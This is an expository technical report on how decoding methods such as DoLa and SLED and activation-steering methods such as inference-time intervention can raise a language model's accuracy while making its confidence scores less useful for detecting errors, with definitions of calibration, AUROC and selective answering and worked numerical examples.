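# Interventions that raise a language model's accuracy but make its confidence less informative

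## What it means for a model's confidence to be informative

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects the next token from that distribution. People use these models to answer questions in many fields, such as medicine, law and programming. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones tend to read just as fluently, so a user who cannot check everything needs some other clue about which answers to distrust.

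A model's confidence is any number taken from it as an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. It is the usual error signal, meaning that people use it to separate wrong answers from right ones. Engineers can make a model answer more questions correctly by changing how it picks tokens, adjusting its internal activations, having it reason step by step, or training it further. Some of these methods also weaken the error signal, which makes the remaining mistakes harder to find.

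Researchers documented this pattern before modern chatbots existed. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) followed an image classifier through training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of its probabilities got worse. They wrote that "the network learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". To judge whether the same has happened to a language model, we need to specify which number counts as its confidence and what that number is supposed to do.

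### Where the number comes from

The most direct source is token probability, the probability that the model assigns to the next token it writes. For an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_L, given a question x, the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(y_L | y₁ … y_L₋₁, x)

Long answers score low on this sum because of their length, so researchers often divide the sum by L. A single-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, avoids this problem because its confidence is the probability of that token.

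Entropy looks at the whole distribution instead of the chosen token. If the options have probabilities p₁ to p_K, then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K options are equally likely. Low entropy means the model favours few options.

Both numbers depend on wording as well as content. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris" without any uncertainty about the city. To avoid this problem, an engineer can have the model answer the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups, which researchers call semantic entropy. If the samples are weighted equally, ten that all agree give a value of 0, and ten split evenly between two groups give log 2, or about 0.69.

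Researchers can also ask the model to write out its confidence as a number, say from 0 to 100, which is called stated confidence. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. This requires answers already marked right or wrong and access to the activations, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

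These sources do not agree very well. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, compared them by AUROC, a measure of ranking defined below, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, a probe scored 0.850 on trivia questions, semantic entropy 0.799 and stated confidence 0.759. On school mathematics problems, the probe scored 0.815, while stated confidence fell to 0.579. With GPT-4o-mini on the trivia questions, stated confidence (0.836) scored higher than semantic entropy (0.813).

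Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, show how sources of confidence can disagree. With the small model Qwen3 4B, a large share of trivia answers had a semantic entropy of almost zero. These included both right answers and wrong ones that the model gave repeatedly. A probe still gave these answers different risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. Overall, the probe was the better detector for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844), but semantic entropy was better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813). The researchers tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and caution that larger ones may fail differently.

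"The model's confidence" is ambiguous unless one specifies how it is measured, because an intervention can make token probabilities uninformative while leaving a probe's signal largely intact.

### Calibration and discrimination

There are two quite different things one might want from a confidence figure. The first is that it be true to its face value. Guo and colleagues give the standard example: of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, perfect calibration means

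P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) distinguish a language model's calibration on the next token from its calibration on answers to questions. A model can predict ordinary text with well-calibrated probabilities and still be overconfident about facts. This report concerns calibration on answers.

Nobody can check the definition exactly with finitely many answers, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. Within bin B_m they compute the share of right answers, acc(B_m), and the mean confidence, conf(B_m). The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by how many of the n answers fall into each bin:

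ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

A value of 0 is perfect. Guo and colleagues, using 15 bins, measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100.

Confidence can also be informative by being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and it depends only on the order of the confidence values. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

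AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, and vice versa. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The second is right only 40% of the time, but it gives 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every incorrect one. Its ECE is a poor 0.4, but its AUROC is 1, so an investor who acts only on predictions with a confidence of 0.6 will never lose money.

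AUROC and ECE also diverge in real models, though less sharply. Across 523 image classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that models with better AUROC generally had better ECE, but the correlation was loose (a rank correlation of −0.44, negative because lower ECE is better). Within one family of architectures, however, ECE worsened as AUROC improved, and the correlation was strong.

The Brier score tries to cover everything with one number. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, where y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

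Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on calibration, discrimination and accuracy, so it is hard to interpret when an intervention changes accuracy. In the stock example, the first model scores about 0.05 and the second 0.16, even though the second has the advantage the investor cares about. For a weather forecaster who must give a probability every day and cannot abstain, the Brier score and ECE would be the sensible measures and AUROC would be irrelevant.

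### Keeping some answers and declining the rest

Most practical uses of an error signal resemble the investor's. A hospital, for example, might accept a model's confident answers and send the rest to a doctor. In this approach, called selective answering, the system keeps an answer when the model's confidence in it is at least a threshold τ. Two quantities describe the result.

coverage = (number of answers with c_i ≥ τ) / n

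error rate among kept answers = (number of wrong answers with c_i ≥ τ) / (number of answers with c_i ≥ τ)

A wrong answer whose confidence clears the threshold τ is an undetected error. Raising τ lowers coverage and, if the confidence signal is informative, also lowers the error rate among the answers given. Galil and colleagues describe an image classifier that is about 95% accurate when it answers everything and 99.5% accurate on the 80% of images where it is most confident.

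Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a and its coverage (the fraction of questions it answers) is c, the ideal system makes no errors as long as c ≤ a. Beyond that point it has no right answers left to add, so its accuracy falls to a/c. A model with 70% accuracy could in principle answer 70% of questions without error. When people complain that a model is "confidently wrong", they are mostly describing the gap between this ideal and the model's actual accuracy-coverage curve, although noisy data and a weak underlying model also widen the gap.

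A respectable AUROC does not guarantee good performance at the strict end of this curve. Phillips and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of questions to hit a target error rate, then measured the error rate on another. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based confidence could not bring the error rate down to 15% at any useful coverage, because confidently wrong answers ranked so high that no threshold could remove them without removing nearly everything else. Adding a probe's score lowered the minimum achievable error rate. AUROC obscures this problem because it averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect answers. It also ignores the consequences of mistakes, which is why *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) denies that any AUROC value marks a model as "useful".

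### What temperature scaling repairs

If an intervention makes a model overconfident, can one not just turn the confidence down? For calibration, often yes. The standard tool is temperature scaling. Before a network produces probabilities it computes a raw score for each option, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit z_j by the same positive number T:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

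Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and a T below 1 sharpens it. Engineers fit T to graded answers held out from training. Because T is positive, dividing by it doesn't change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

On the CIFAR-100 classifier mentioned above, Guo and colleagues used this single number to reduce ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

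Temperature scaling does not change how answers are ranked when the confidence in a single-token answer is m, the gap between its two largest logits. Scaling divides every gap by the same temperature T, so every pair of answers keeps its order and AUROC stays the same. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes this both for the gap and for the largest logit on its own. With only two options, it also holds for the probability of the chosen one, because that probability equals 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)), which rises with m. More generally, any recalibration that applies a strictly increasing function to the final confidence scores preserves their order.

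With three or more options, the probability of the chosen one depends on all the other logits, so changing the temperature T can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one question and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The first question has the higher confidence at T = 1 (0.576 versus 0.512) but the lower confidence at T = 3 (0.411 versus 0.428).

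Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps require finely tuned logits, and in their experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but barely changed selective answering. Galil and colleagues found that it improved AUROC for most of their classifiers, which chose among a thousand categories. But the improvements came mainly where the fitted T was below 1, and AUROC tended to get worse where T was above 1, which is the adjustment that corrects overconfidence. So even the more favourable evidence gives little reason to expect temperature scaling to restore a ranking that overconfidence has damaged.

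Other recalibration methods can make confidence less informative. Histogram binning replaces each confidence score with one of perhaps ten values. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that it lowered AUROC, because answers that share a value can no longer be told apart.

When a model writes longer answers, changing the temperature T changes the text itself and how much the samples agree, so the discussion above does not cover that case. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the AUROC of a confidence score built from several samples typically rose as T increased from very low values to about 0.7, though the best setting differed for each dataset.

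### One hundred answers and two interventions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and its confidence in each answer is either high or low. Ten right answers and 24 wrong ones have low confidence. A user who keeps only the 66 high-confidence answers gets 60 right ones and 6 undetected errors, an error rate of 9.1%.

When a model gives only two confidence values, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers that have high confidence and the share of wrong answers that have low confidence. If 60 of 70 right answers have high confidence and 24 of 30 wrong answers have low confidence, AUROC is (60/70 + 24/30)/2, or about 0.83.

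Consider two interventions on this model. Intervention A raises accuracy to 74%, but only 4 right answers and 8 wrong ones now have low confidence. Intervention B corrects 20 of the 24 low-confidence errors, gives the corrected answers high confidence, and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong | 70 / 30 | 74 / 26 | 90 / 10 |
| Low confidence: right / wrong | 10 / 24 | 4 / 8 | 10 / 4 |
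| Answers kept (coverage, %) | 66 | 88 | 86 |
| Undetected errors | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Error rate among kept answers | 9.1% | 20.5% | 7.0% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The two interventions look nearly the same by AUROC, but their effects on the user are very different. Intervention A reduced wrong answers by four but tripled confident wrong answers from 6 to 18, which made the model's confidence less informative. The user also receives ten more confident right answers than before, but has no way to separate them from the errors. Accepting fewer confident answers does not help, because the user cannot tell the 88 apart. A random 66 of them would contain 13.5 errors on average, compared with 6 before the intervention.

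Under B, the 6 confident errors remain, and the signal still misses them. AUROC falls because most of the low-confidence errors, which the signal did catch, have become correct answers. The signal caught 24 of the original 30 errors (80%), but it catches only 4 of the remaining 10 (40%). This is the selection effect, in which measured discrimination drops because an intervention has fixed the errors that were easy to detect and left the hard ones.

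Recalibration does not make the model's confidence as informative as it was before A either. Suppose high confidence is 0.91 and low confidence is 0.29, almost exactly the original accuracy of the two groups. After A, confident answers are right only 80% of the time, and ECE has risen from nearly zero to about 0.11. An engineer can bring ECE back to nearly zero by relabeling 0.91 as 0.80 and 0.29 as 0.33, but the same 88 confident answers still include the same 18 errors.

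Researchers have known for some time that AUROC behaves like this. Galil and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by Ding and colleagues that reverses B. Making a classifier's least confident right answers wrong, without changing any of its confidence scores, lowers its accuracy but raises its AUROC. Galil and colleagues reply that a real model would be unlikely to change an answer and keep exactly the same confidence in it, and that accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated (0.03) across their 523 classifiers. This is a fair defence of using AUROC to compare unrelated models, but a much weaker one for comparing the same model before and after an intervention, because the intervention may well correct mainly the answers the model was already unsure about.

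*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that AUROCs for error detection are never directly comparable across models, because each model has its own set of errors to detect. This view is stricter than necessary. AUROC still measures how well a given signal separates correct from incorrect answers in a given set, and the number of undetected errors at a stated coverage provides much of the information that AUROC omits.

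A lower AUROC alone cannot show that an intervention has made a model's confidence less informative. AUROC can fall because the model has become confident in more wrong answers, or because the intervention has removed the easy errors. Real interventions will usually do some of both, and separating the two effects takes further tests, such as comparing the same questions before and after. This distinction applies to every later case, from changes in decoding to reinforcement learning.

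## Decoding that contrasts a model's layers

Decoding turns a model's token probabilities into text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, selects the most probable token at every step. Changing only the decoding leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the original probabilities remain available even if the change makes the confidence scores less informative.

In *DoLa* (short for "decoding by contrasting layers"), Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced a well-known method for making a model more factual. A language model passes text through layers (32 in the smallest model they used) and normally computes token probabilities only after the last one. They assume that facts enter the computation late. In their example, when a model is asked for the capital of Washington state, the probability of Seattle is similar at every layer, while the probability of Olympia, the right answer,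 grows in the higher layers. A method that favours tokens whose probability grows across layers should therefore favour Olympia.

### How DoLa computes a distribution

DoLa first takes the activations at several earlier layers and passes each set through the output stage that normally follows the last layer. This gives a distribution q_j for each of these layers j, alongside the usual final distribution q_N.

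It then picks one early layer to contrast with the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

JSD(q_N, q_j) = ½ Σ q_N log(q_N / m) + ½ Σ q_j log(q_j / m), where m = (q_N + q_j) / 2

The divergence is zero for identical distributions. For each token, DoLa selects the layer M where the divergence is largest. It selects from one block of layers, such as the upper half, which the engineer chooses using validation questions. Chuang and colleagues found that the divergence stays high into the last layers for names and dates but becomes small from the middle layers onward for words such as "was" and "the".

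DoLa then applies a plausibility cutoff, keeping a token only if its final-layer probability is at least α times that of the most probable token, with α = 0.1. Without this cutoff, a token with a final-layer probability of one in a million could be selected because its early-layer probability was one in a billion.

Each remaining token gets the score log(q_N / q_M), and a softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Since exponentiating a log-ratio returns the ratio, the result is

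p̂(x) = [q_N(x) / q_M(x)] / Σ_w [q_N(w) / q_M(w)]

where the sum runs over the tokens that passed the cutoff. For longer text, Chuang and colleagues also penalise tokens the model has already used, because the contrast sometimes made repetition more likely.

### What the contrast does to confidence

Suppose three cities are the only possible next tokens. All three pass the cutoff, which is 0.05 here.

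| | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Early layer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ratio | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| After the contrast | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The model's confidence in the first city rises from 0.50 to 0.81, and the entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.58. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the first city is the right answer, so its probability rises by the same amount if it is wrong. In that case, a selective system with a threshold of 0.7 now gives a wrong answer that it would otherwise have withheld.

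The extra confidence is informative only if the scores of right answers grow more across the layers than those of wrong answers. But *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) notes that growth can just as well reflect "an increasingly confident mistake". *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gap between the two largest logits in Mistral 7B. For both right and wrong answers, the gap stayed near zero through about the first 85% of the layers and then widened to more than 4. The study covered only answers with a final probability of at least 0.95, so late growth may still help to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model is less sure.

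The contrast can also change the answer, which is its purpose. If the early layer had given the three cities probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the second city would rank first with 0.77. If both layers give the same probabilities, the contrast flattens the distribution, because every ratio is 1 and all the surviving tokens become equally likely.

The cutoff distorts confidence even without the contrast. If the most probable token has a final probability above 1/(1 + α), about 0.91 for α = 0.1, the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that probability. The cutoff then removes them all, and the top token's probability becomes exactly 1. One-token answers at 0.92 and 0.999 therefore get the same score, and recalibrating the new scores can't separate them. Strict selective answering depends on how these high-confidence answers are ranked.

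A later method, Self Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED), also draws on the early layers but does not divide by their probabilities. *SLED* (2024) presents it as a way to use knowledge latent in the model. SLED estimates a better distribution from the early layers, then moves the final logits towards it, much as a training step would. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, give an example in which the model is asked for the capital of British Columbia, and SLED raises the probability of Victoria and lowers that of the better-known Vancouver.

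### Measured effects on the error signal

In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) directly tested how these methods affect confidence. Their main comparison used Llama 2 7B Chat, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B trained on human preferences. The models answered 17,210 trivia questions from TriviaQA, summarised BBC articles, translated German into English and solved 164 programming problems. The researchers measured confidence in two ways, by the log-probability of the whole output and by the average entropy per token.

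A summary is not simply right or wrong, so AUROC does not suit it. Hashimoto and colleagues used the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) instead. To compute it, one ranks the outputs by confidence, discards them one at a time starting with the least confident, and plots the average quality of those that remain. The ratio compares the area under this curve, A_conf, with the area A_ideal from discarding the worst outputs first and the area A_rand from discarding at random:

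PRR = 100 · (A_conf − A_rand) / (A_ideal − A_rand)

A perfect ranking scores 100, a random ranking scores 0, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0. Hashimoto and colleagues give a simpler formula, A_conf / A_ideal, but their negative scores make sense only if the random baseline is subtracted, as is usual for this measure.

The table shows the ratio under greedy decoding and then under DoLa. The last three rows come from their additional experiments, and the averages for the 13B and 14B models leave out summarisation.

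| Model | Average over tasks, sequence probability | Average over tasks, entropy | TriviaQA only, sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 20.95 → 19.06 | 17.89 → 14.28 | 62.97 → 61.15 |
| Llama 3 8B (preference-trained) | 23.60 → 19.67 | 22.36 → 17.97 | 20.80 → 20.11 |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.45 → 30.79 | 26.82 → 25.36 | 64.85 → 63.90 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30.22 → 34.42 | 29.38 → 18.09 | 57.08 → 55.64 |
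| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 26.90 → 26.10 | 28.22 → 24.95 | 67.56 → 64.58 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 42.07 → 41.89 | 43.56 → 40.40 | 71.44 → 65.00 |

DoLa lowered four of the averages by sequence probability and raised two. The reported averages for Llama 2 7B do not match the seven scores printed beside them. Those scores average 24.60 for greedy decoding and 23.36 for DoLa, so the drop may be smaller than reported. For Llama 3, translation accounts for about half of the drop and programming for a third. The programming scores have a standard deviation of six to eight points because the test has only 164 problems.

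The other two columns are more consistent. DoLa lowered the average on all six models when entropy was the confidence measure. It also lowered the ratio by sequence probability on all six for trivia questions, the closest of these tasks to ordinary question answering. That ratio fell by less than two points on four models, but by 3.0 and 6.4 points on the two Qwen models, the newest in the comparison.

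DoLa roughly halved entropy on TriviaQA, from 0.13 to 0.05 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.80 to 0.41 for Llama 3 and from 0.44 to 0.26 for Zephyr. The lower ratios indicate that it also changed the order of the answers, because sharpening every answer without changing their order would not have hurt the ranking.

SLED's very poor results deserve little weight. On Llama 2 7B, the only model for which Hashimoto and colleagues report SLED, its ratio by sequence probability was −12.68 for trivia and −19.69 on average. However, its average negative log-probability on trivia was −1,721, and a negative log-probability cannot fall below zero if the probabilities are at most 1, so the scores were probably never normalised. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) also reports that its team had to upgrade SLED's code for newer models and asked SLED's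 developers for help in reproducing their results.

Contrastive search did better than either. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with early layers, and its purpose is to prevent repetitive text. As *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) sets out, it considers the k most probable tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

(1 − α) · p(v) − α · (greatest similarity between v and any earlier token)

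where α is a weight between 0 and 1, and the similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the tokens. On the three main models its average ratio by sequence probability was 21.55, 24.01 and 31.43, in each case slightly above greedy decoding. (Averaging the printed scores for Llama 2 erases its small lead there.) Hashimoto and colleagues credit the reduced repetition, since repetition makes models overconfident. They also note that contrastive search keeps the original probabilities: the penalty affects which token the system picks, but p(v) itself stays as it was.

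DoLa's error signal got worse, but its answers mostly improved, though usually only slightly. The appendix gives 14 quality scores across two of the three main models, and DoLa raised 11 of them. On trivia, the overlap with the reference answers rose from 11.36 to 11.60 for Llama 2 and from 5.75 to 5.86 for Llama 3. The largest change in programming was a drop from 39.6% to 33.5% of problems solved for Llama 3. Because the trivia answers improved so little, the selection effect can explain only a little of the fall in the ratio on trivia.

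The overlap scores are very low for models that can answer most trivia questions. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured 75.6% accuracy on TriviaQA for the closely related Llama 3 8B Instruct. The overlap scores are probably low because the models wrote long answers and the references are short. Overlap then depends heavily on length, as does the probability of a whole sequence, so the trivia ratios may partly measure length instead of correctness. Repeating the experiment with answers marked right or wrong would be more convincing.

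### Whether the accuracy gain still exists

Chuang and colleagues originally tested DoLa on the first LLaMA models, from 2023, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 26.9% to 40.8% for the 7B model and from 34.8% to 49.2% for the 65B model.

Some of that improvement came from answering more often. TruthfulQA counts a refusal to comment as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, the 33B model's refusals dropped from 38.1% to 8.2%, and its truthful and informative answers rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. But its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so it made more false statements. Users can take a refusal as a sign that the model may not know, and DoLa removed most of those signs for this model. The other three sizes became both more truthful and more informative.

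Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found a separate problem in the multiple-choice scores. The original evaluation summed DoLa's log-ratios across an answer's tokens without the final softmax, so an answer's length could raise or lower its score. In that evaluation, DoLa raised LLaMA 7B's score for how much probability goes to the true options from 0.41 to 0.64. With the softmax restored, the score with DoLa is 0.52.

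That is still a gain, but it did not extend to most other models. Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models, searching over layers and cutoffs for each, and found clear improvements on TruthfulQA only for the first LLaMA and for Pythia, another early model. Scores for Llama 3 at 8B and 70B did not change. Qwen 2 72B got worse, picking the right option 39% of the time instead of 44%. When they traced probabilities through the layers, those of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so a contrast with earlier layers can do little to separate them.

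Sun's results support the same conclusion. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, all seven DoLa settings scored between 58% and 60% for truthful and informative answers, against about 61% for greedy decoding. Sun had to write a new implementation because the official code does not run on Llama 3. Under the study's stricter controls, rerunning an evaluation changed scores by about 1.3 points. The results show no sign of a 12-point gain, though they do not establish that DoLa does harm.

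Sun also tested contrastive decoding, an older method that subtracts the predictions of a separate, weaker model. Chuang and colleagues based their score on this method. As the weight on the subtraction grew from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, while the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%. The share that were both fell from 66% to 40%, as the model became more cautious but no more knowledgeable.

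Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, attribute DoLa's weakness on newer models to how it selects a layer. The layer that differs most from the final one is often the earliest available, whose readout is close to noise. Over 1,000 trivia prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, that readout's average entropy was 11.75, compared with 11.76 for a uniform distribution over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the readout's 25 most probable tokens was among the final layer's top 25.

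If q_M is the same for every token, it cancels out of DoLa's formula. This leaves the final layer's distribution with the unlikely tokens removed and the rest scaled up, so the most probable token is still the one greedy decoding would have picked, but its probability can change. Suppose the top token has probability 0.50, the second has 0.20, and many tokens below the cutoff share the other 0.30. After the cut, the top token has 0.71. On another question, the final layer gives two tokens 0.60 and 0.40, and both stay unchanged. The first answer had lower confidence than the second before the cut and has higher confidence after it, so DoLa disturbs the error signal without changing either answer.

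Yu and colleagues' accuracy figures fit this account. On TriviaQA, DoLa raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 67.00% to 67.29% and barely changed Llama 3.2 3B's. Their own method builds the contrast from a copy of the model with some layers removed, which gives a much more informative reference, but it reached only 67.49% on the same questions. But on TruthfulQA, DoLa raised their combined score for the 8B model from 37.3 to 52.6. As with the old 33B model, truthfulness fell (from 88.9% to 79.1%) and informativeness rose.

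Among layer-based methods, SLED has the best evidence of improving accuracy on recent models. Rashtchian and Juan, who helped develop it, report that it improved accuracy by up to 16% on two challenging datasets, compared with both the original model and DoLa, and that the models it helped include Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral. They report only accuracy, and nobody has properly measured SLED's effect on confidence.

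### Reading confidence from the unmodified distribution

The system can avoid these problems by choosing each token with the contrast but recording that token's probability under q_N, the final layer's ordinary distribution. DoLa already computes q_N, so recording this probability takes almost no extra computation.

Wherever DoLa writes the same answer as greedy decoding, recording the unmodified probabilities restores greedy decoding's confidence exactly. When the contrast overrides the model's first choice, the token it picks was not the most probable under q_N, so its unmodified probability can be at most 0.5. In the earlier example, the second city won with 0.77 after the contrast, but its recorded confidence would be 0.40. Every correction therefore looks doubtful, including the good ones. Some doubt is reasonable because DoLa seems to help newer models only rarely, but with a method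 that corrected many errors, the same rule would send many right answers for checking.

The remedy also cannot help when the model was already confident in a wrong answer. Huang, Li and colleagues counted 324 wrong answers to which Llama 3 8B Instruct assigned a probability of at least 0.95. DoLa reduced that number only to 297, while keeping 97.1% of the right answers.

No published experiment appears to have tested the remedy with DoLa or SLED. The closest is contrastive search, which selects tokens by one score and leaves another intact for measuring confidence. Its results are encouraging, but it also changes the text by avoiding repetition, so its slightly better ratios cannot be attributed to the intact probabilities alone. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) instead uses unmodified confidence to decide when to intervene, and contrasts only at steps where that confidence falls below a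 threshold. This leaves the probabilities of confident tokens unchanged but still alters the probabilities at uncertain steps, where a warning matters most.

A direct test would need only one run of DoLa on questions with marked answers. A researcher would record both probabilities for every token and compare how well each ranks the answers. Because both would rank the same answers, the selection effect could not distort the result.

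## Steering a model's activations toward truth or confidence

Engineers can also intervene before the decoding step by changing the model's activations as it generates text, a method called activation steering. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Unlike DoLa, however, it does not compute the ordinary token probabilities along the way, so recovering them requires a second run without steering.

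### Inference-time intervention

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier tokens. Inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method from 2023, adds a fixed vector to the output of selected heads. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, set out the steps. The engineer runs the model on answers already marked true or false and records the output h of every head at the last token. For each head, the engineer then trains a probe that estimates the probability that the answer is true:

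p(true | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The engineer keeps only the heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out answers. For each of these heads, subtracting the average output on false answers from the average on true ones gives a direction, which the engineer scales to length 1. If θ is that direction and α is the chosen strength, the head's output at every step of writing becomes

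h′ = h + α · θ

Both θ and α are the same for every question.

Some evidence suggests that steering can work. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the activations for right and wrong answers differ mainly in their averages. Comparing an answer's activations with the two averages detected errors about as well as a trained probe, and steering along the direction between them changed the hallucination rate of Qwen2 7B by 9.1 percentage points. But a probe trained on one dataset had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, so a steering vector learned from questions about common misconceptions, for example, may be of little use on a reading test.

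### Why a constant push also raises confidence in wrong answers

Suppose the engineer uses one of ITI's own probes as the error signal. After steering, the probe's raw score is

w · (h + αθ) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · θ)

The last term is the same for every answer. If it equals 1, it raises a right answer's raw score from 2 to 3 and a wrong answer's from 0.5 to 1.5. The right answer's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.95, and the wrong one's from 0.62 to 0.82. A selective system with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the wrong answer before this change and accept it afterward.

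The order of the two answers hasn't changed, so AUROC is the same and a new threshold would fix the problem. The effect on token probabilities is harder to predict because the activations pass through further layers after the push, which can turn the same push into a large change on one question and a small one on another. Since neither θ nor α depends on whether the current answer is right, there is no reason to expect the larger increases to go to the right answers.

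Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a fixed vector can strongly change the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, and with it the model's behaviour. They gave the model factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for declining to answer. They then took the difference between its activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to declining and on 25 where it barely did. Because the model had answered all 50 correctly, this difference reflected confidence and not correctness. They added the difference, or its opposite, to the model's activations while it answered 500 other questions.

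The model declined 66.5% of the questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the answers and the option to decline, and most of the rest from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence. So confidence is one cause of the model's decision to answer, and an engineer can change it without giving the model any new knowledge.

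Per 100 questions, the model went from about 20 right and 14 wrong answers to about 50 right and 43 wrong. The number of wrong answers reaching a user tripled, even though accuracy among the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were right about half the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible might therefore still prefer the confident version, but a hospital probably would not.

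### What ITI does in practice

Miao and colleagues compared ITI with unsteered models on the multiple-choice tests MMLU (academic subjects), RACE (reading comprehension) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). These are their results for Mistral 7B, in per cent, including those for their own method, CORAL.

| | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, ITI | Accuracy, CORAL | ECE, unsteered | ECE, ITI | ECE, CORAL |
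|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.34 | 59.02 | 64.22 | 18.46 | 17.74 | 3.27 |
| RACE | 61.43 | 61.45 | 74.93 | 3.18 | 11.97 | 3.08 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.71 | 66.69 | 74.38 | 15.00 | 16.29 | 8.78 |

At face value, ITI made the model no more accurate on any of the tests and nearly quadrupled its calibration error on RACE. That would be a poor result, but not a tradeoff between calibration and accuracy.

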